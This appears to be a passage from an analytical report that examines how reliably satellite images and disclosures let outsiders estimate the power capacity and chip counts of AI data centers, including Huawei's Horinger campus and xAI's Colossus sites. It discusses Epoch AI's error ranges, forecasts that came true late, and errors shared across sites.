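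Epoch leaves Building 3 out of the projection because construction had not started by August 2026. At the usual pace, it is very unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. Epoch also mentions a report that a second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings, but calls that phase unconfirmed. Fifty buildings of the average size so far would have about 3,600 MW of capacity, more than twelve times what the four densely cooled buildings have now. Huawei's campus at Wuhu may overtake Horinger well before any such expansion. Xataka reports a target of about 151,000 H100e at Wuhu for December 2027.

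### Responses to the estimate

There is no widely reported response from Huawei or the Chinese authorities, and no other group seems to have published its own estimate for the campus. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* gives the same 286 MW, 304 MW and 230 MW as Xataka, but both articles are based only on Epoch's work, so their agreement doesn't make the numbers more certain.

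Huawei could show how full the campus is by publishing a single figure. Without Huawei's help, a second team could test the 286 MW estimate by buying the images and recounting the cooling towers, but that couldn't show how many racks are full or which chips are in them.

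## How accurate the estimates have been, and where they break down

Nobody outside Huawei can compare the Horinger estimate with a meter reading or a list of chips. The best evidence on how far to trust it comes from other sites where someone later published reliable figures. Nearly all of those sites are American.

### Epoch's tests of its cooling model

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and it calls its estimates for them "near-perfect". In other cases it had a less certain reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Based on further analysis, it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

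The text of Epoch's methodology doesn't give the number of reference sites, and the only one it identifies is Google's site in Omaha. It mentions no check in China or the Gulf. Analysts also need more than an accurate cooling capacity, because the Omaha cooling towers could support far more IT power than Epoch lists for the building.

Epoch says that its largest error was initially higher, and that it then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The 77–118% range therefore shows how well the model fits sites Epoch used to adjust it, and errors at new sites are probably larger.

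A formula can seem more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same sites used to tune it. Suppose its results are 20%, 30% and 40% too high at three reference sites. Dividing every result by 1.3 changes the errors to about −8%, zero and +8%. But at a fourth site, where the original result is 60% too high, the corrected one is still 23% too high. A fairer test would be to tune the formula on all but one of the reference sites, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each site. Epoch may have done something similar to arrive at the factor of 1.4, but its methodology doesn't describe the analysis.

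If the factor of 1.4 is right, an estimate of 100 MW means the true value is between 71 and 140 MW 80% of the time. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range is 60 to 167 MW, and about one estimate in 120 is wrong by a factor of two or more.

Large mistakes are more common than that bell curve implies. Over two months, Epoch cut its estimate of the power running at Horinger on March 5, 2026 from 150 MW to 42 MW, mostly because it changed its mind about which buildings had opened. Under the bell curve, an error that large would happen about once in a million estimates. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best read as the error when an analyst has correctly identified the equipment and the buildings that are running. It doesn't cover mistakes about either, such as the misidentification at Fairwater.

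### Several figures for Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for xAI's first Colossus site range from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. But any published capacity in that range would have agreed equally well. At Epoch's usual power per chip, the range corresponds to 138,000 to 344,000 H100s. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database as a research fellow, so this was not an outside audit.

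The 300 MW is itself less certain than it looks, because similar figures for Colossus 1 measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Power needed by 200,000 chips, probably including cooling |
| 300 MW | The Memphis utility | Grid power that xAI requested |
| Over 300 MW | Anthropic, which rents the site | Probably IT power |
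| 340 MW | Epoch AI | IT power |
| About 500 MW | Cleanview | Power supply from the grid and turbines together |

The first row probably includes cooling. For the older database of chip clusters, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, then by PUE to account for cooling and other overhead. For 200,000 chips of 700 W each, the servers alone would need 255 MW, and a PUE of about 1.18 brings the total to 300 MW.

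Cleanview's figure is the highest because it measures power supply. Cleanview counted 12 remaining turbines in satellite images, which provide 198 MW at about 16.5 MW each, and added 300 MW from the grid, for a total of 498 MW. This is compatible with Epoch's figure of 340 MW of IT power, because at a peak PUE of 1.4 the site would need 476 MW in total.

A capacity estimate can be wrong even when the equipment count is right, because it also depends on the assumed output of each unit. Cleanview also counted 119 battery units at the site and estimated their capacity at about 120 MW, but the site reportedly has 150 MW. Cleanview either missed some units or underestimated the output of each one.

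Anthropic's figure only weakly confirms Epoch's 340 MW, since "over 300" would also be true of 400. Epoch also appears to have calculated the 340 MW from chips, so the agreement doesn't test the cooling model. Epoch gives 139 MW for the first 100,000 chips, so 200,000 of them would need 278 MW. SemiAnalysis counted another 30,000 GB200s at the site in September 2025. At about 2.1 kW each, these bring the total to about 340 MW.

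The estimated number of chips is better supported. When xAI announced its deal with Anthropic, it put the total at over 220,000, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 230,000. However, Elon Musk had already published some of the chip counts, so the two figures are not fully independent.

### Colossus 2, before and after the filing

Colossus 2 is a stronger test because SpaceX later disclosed the site's chip count and power in its stock-market filing. On September 16, 2025, SemiAnalysis published an estimate that the 119 chillers it had counted could cool about 110,000 GB200s. The filing gave the same chip count for the first cluster.

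That match is impressive, but it probably wasn't a blind prediction. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's original description of the site, which gave the same 110,000 chips and attributed the figure partly to Musk's earlier posts. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it got from 200 MW of cooling to 110,000 chips, which implies 1.8 kW per chip. Epoch's current figures for the cluster imply 2.2 kW per chip. At that rate, the same cooling would have supported only 92,000 chips.

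Epoch's entry for Colossus 2 allows two comparisons between the cooling model and the filing. The filing states how much power the servers use, and Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment.

| | First cluster, October 2025 | All clusters, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server power, based on the filing | 210 MW | At least 830 MW |
| IT power, with 14% added | 239 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power that the cooling could support | 200 MW | About 850 MW |
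| Cooling estimate as a share of IT power | 84% | 90% |
| Cooling estimate as a share of server power | 95% | 102% |

Both cooling estimates are within the factor of 1.4. They nearly match server power but are somewhat lower than IT power, so part of the apparent error depends on the 14% allowance.

Epoch AI revised these entries after reading the filing, so its staff knew the disclosed figures when they judged the cooling estimates to be consistent. They also used the electricity supply as a check. They estimated from the turbines that the site could support about 900 MW of IT power in June 2026, 5% less than the 946 MW they adopted.

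The clearest success for satellite images was in refuting a claim about capacity. Musk claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, and Epoch responded two days later with its estimate of 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware.

SpaceX's filing supports Epoch's estimate. It lists two clusters of 110,000 chips each and a later expansion of at least 220,000, for a total of at least 440,000. Epoch believes only the first cluster was running in January, with 239 MW of IT power. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, an analysis of the filing, reports that the company put the two Colossus sites together at about 1.0 GW of computing power. If the first site accounts for roughly 300 MW of that, Colossus 2 had about 700 MW, several months after Musk had claimed a gigawatt for it alone.

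Epoch could refute the claim without an accurate estimate because the gap was so large. A claim of 450 MW would have been much harder to dispute, since 350 MW times 1.4 is 490 MW.

### Forecasts that came true late

Epoch AI's forecasts of when sites will reach a given size have been less accurate than its estimates of existing equipment. In November 2025, it forecast the month in which each of five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Later figures allow a rough check of three of these forecasts, and all three were too early.

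Epoch first expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in January it moved the forecast to May, which proved much closer. It later reported that the site had 490 MW of IT power on April 6, or 686 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4, and had passed 1 GW by June 15. Epoch also expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July, but the six buildings delivered by September needed only about 880 MW.

The third site, Microsoft's in Fayetteville, Georgia, was due in March, and Epoch described it as a borderline case. It is apparently the campus Epoch now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, with 636 MW of IT power. That would be 763 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 890 MW at 1.4. Epoch may have lowered its estimate of the site's eventual size, or construction may still be behind the original schedule.

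These errors probably have a common cause. Epoch AI defines each construction milestone as the earliest date it expects a site to have reached a threshold, so delays can only make the forecast too early. Companies' own schedules are usually optimistic too. Several of Epoch's opening dates for Horinger have also moved later, two of them by more than ten months. Its forecast for Horinger in 2028 is therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

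### Combining two errors

An estimate of computing performance has at least two large sources of error, the site's power and the amount of computing per watt. Suppose the 80% range for power is a factor of 1.4 either way and the range for computing per watt is a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, the combined factor is

e^√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.7

The formula uses logarithms because the two quantities are multiplied. Multiplying the factors directly gives 2.1, but that assumes both errors are large and in the same direction, which is unlikely if they are independent. For a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), the 80% range is about 59,000 to 170,000.

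The factor of 1.5 for the error in computing per watt is only illustrative, and it is low for China. At VNET's Ulanqab campus, the plausible guesses about chips differ by more than a factor of two. There is no firm rule about which error matters more, but in this example better information about chips helps most. Reducing the error in computing per watt to a factor of 1.2 would lower the combined factor to about 1.5, while the same improvement in the power estimate would lower it only to about 1.6.

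### Errors that many sites share

If errors at different sites were independent, analysts could estimate a country's total much more accurately than any single site. For ten equally large sites, each with an 80% range of a factor of 1.4, the range for the total would be a factor of about 1.1. For a hundred such sites, it would be about 1.03.

But the estimates for different sites share many assumptions. Epoch uses the same cooling formulas everywhere, the same 14% for other IT equipment, and usually one of two values for peak PUE. Its older database used a multiplier of 1.82 for all clusters, although the figure came from an Nvidia H100 server. If one of these values is wrong, it skews every estimate that uses it in the same direction.

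If the correlation between the errors at any two sites is 0.5, the factor is about 1.28 for the total of ten sites and 1.27 for the total of a hundred. At that point, measuring ten more sites would help less than finding out how much power one Huawei server actually uses.

Errors shared by similar sites affect comparisons between them less than they affect the estimate for each site. If every Ascend 910C draws 1.6 kW, analysts who assume 1.4 kW will overestimate the number of chips at both Horinger and Ulanqab by 14%. The ratio between the two sites stays the same, but the error distorts comparisons between Chinese and American sites and estimates of China's share of the world's computing power.

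Estimates for Chinese sites probably share more errors with each other than with estimates for American sites, because most rely on the same guesses about Huawei's chips and on cooling formulas that nobody has publicly tested on Chinese machines. Estimates for American sites whose chips have been disclosed avoid many of these assumptions.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, before Epoch introduced its data center database, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine from images the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption. The evidence since then differs for each of the three.

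Their objection is strongest for chip type. The Federation concedes that optical satellites cannot directly observe chips or other indoor hardware. Epoch infers the type from purchases, company statements and dates, and only the dates come partly from images. There seems to be no public example of anyone identifying a chip from images alone.

Colossus 2 shows how much the estimated number of chips depends on the type assumed. Suppose an analyst in September 2025 had seen the image with 200 MW of cooling but knew nothing about xAI's purchases. Assuming either H100s or B200s would have given a useful estimate. With H100s, it would have been about 138,000 chips, 25% more than the 110,000 that SpaceX later disclosed. With B200s, it would have been 92,000, or 16% too few.

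The estimate of computing performance would have been much less accurate. The 138,000 H100s would count as 138,000 H100e, about half the 278,000 that Epoch now gives for the cluster. With the correct chip, the estimate would have been about 232,000 H100e. Heim and Pilz's objection therefore applies more strongly to computing power, which they were concerned about tracking, than to the number of chips.

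Whether they were right about power depends on what they meant by consumption. If they meant capacity, the results at Colossus 2 and Epoch's reference sites are good evidence that they were wrong, at least where the cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly. If they meant the power a site draws at a given moment, they still appear to be right. The Federation itself describes estimates from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not exact measurements of energy use.

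| Quantity | Evidence since 2024 | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Analysts still rely on purchases and disclosures | Yes |
| Number of chips | Within about 25% at Colossus 2 with either of two guesses about the type | Partly |
| Power capacity | 77–118% of reference values, after tuning | Mostly not, at well-documented American sites |
| Power draw at a given moment | No published test against metered data | Yes |

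The Federation's main reply is that images have other uses, such as checking construction and equipment independently of the owner and supporting broad estimates of capacity. At Colossus 1, for example, the Federation counted 12 turbines in an October 2025 image, below the 15 that xAI's permit allowed, and concluded that xAI was complying. The image is good evidence that xAI had removed most of the 35 turbines photographed that spring, but it couldn't show how much the remaining 12 were running or polluting.

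Epoch doesn't discuss Heim and Pilz in its methodology, but it implicitly accepts part of their objection by preferring to calculate power from chips when it can. Permits and chip disclosures are scarce in China, so estimates there depend more on images. The objection therefore matters more in China than at the American sites that have provided most of the evidence against it.

### China in the older databases

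*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Heim and Pilz also co-wrote, shows how researchers tracked China's computing power before Epoch's current database. It covers 501 leading systems from 2019 to early 2025, relying mostly on company announcements, records of notable AI models, and the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Owners submit their machines to the Top500 voluntarily, so a Chinese owner could disappear from the list by not taking part.

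The researchers estimated that their database covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the database and China 15%. They said coverage varied between companies, sectors and types of hardware, but thought the overall distribution was broadly representative.

China's true share could have been quite different from the database's figure if coverage varied by country. If the database included 10% of China's computing power, 20% of America's and 15% of everyone else's, China's true share would have been about 25%. If the Chinese and American coverage rates were reversed, it would have been 8%.

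Later estimates based on chip supply put China's share at 9–10%. The older figure could still have been right, because the estimates cover different periods and sets of chips, and American companies were adding chips quickly. But the difference shows why a share of known systems is a poor substitute for a share of all systems when only a tenth or a fifth are known.

Epoch's researchers also couldn't find the rated power of some Chinese chips, which they needed to calculate a cluster's total power. An appendix to the 2025 study says Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but concludes that this had not affected the database's coverage. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion, because they would need a reliable total for China to know what share was missing.

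Epoch's current database has much better coverage of large new sites. Epoch estimated that the database covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, as 404 Media reported, and 45% a year later. But the database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so the 2025 study may still be the better public record of China's older systems.
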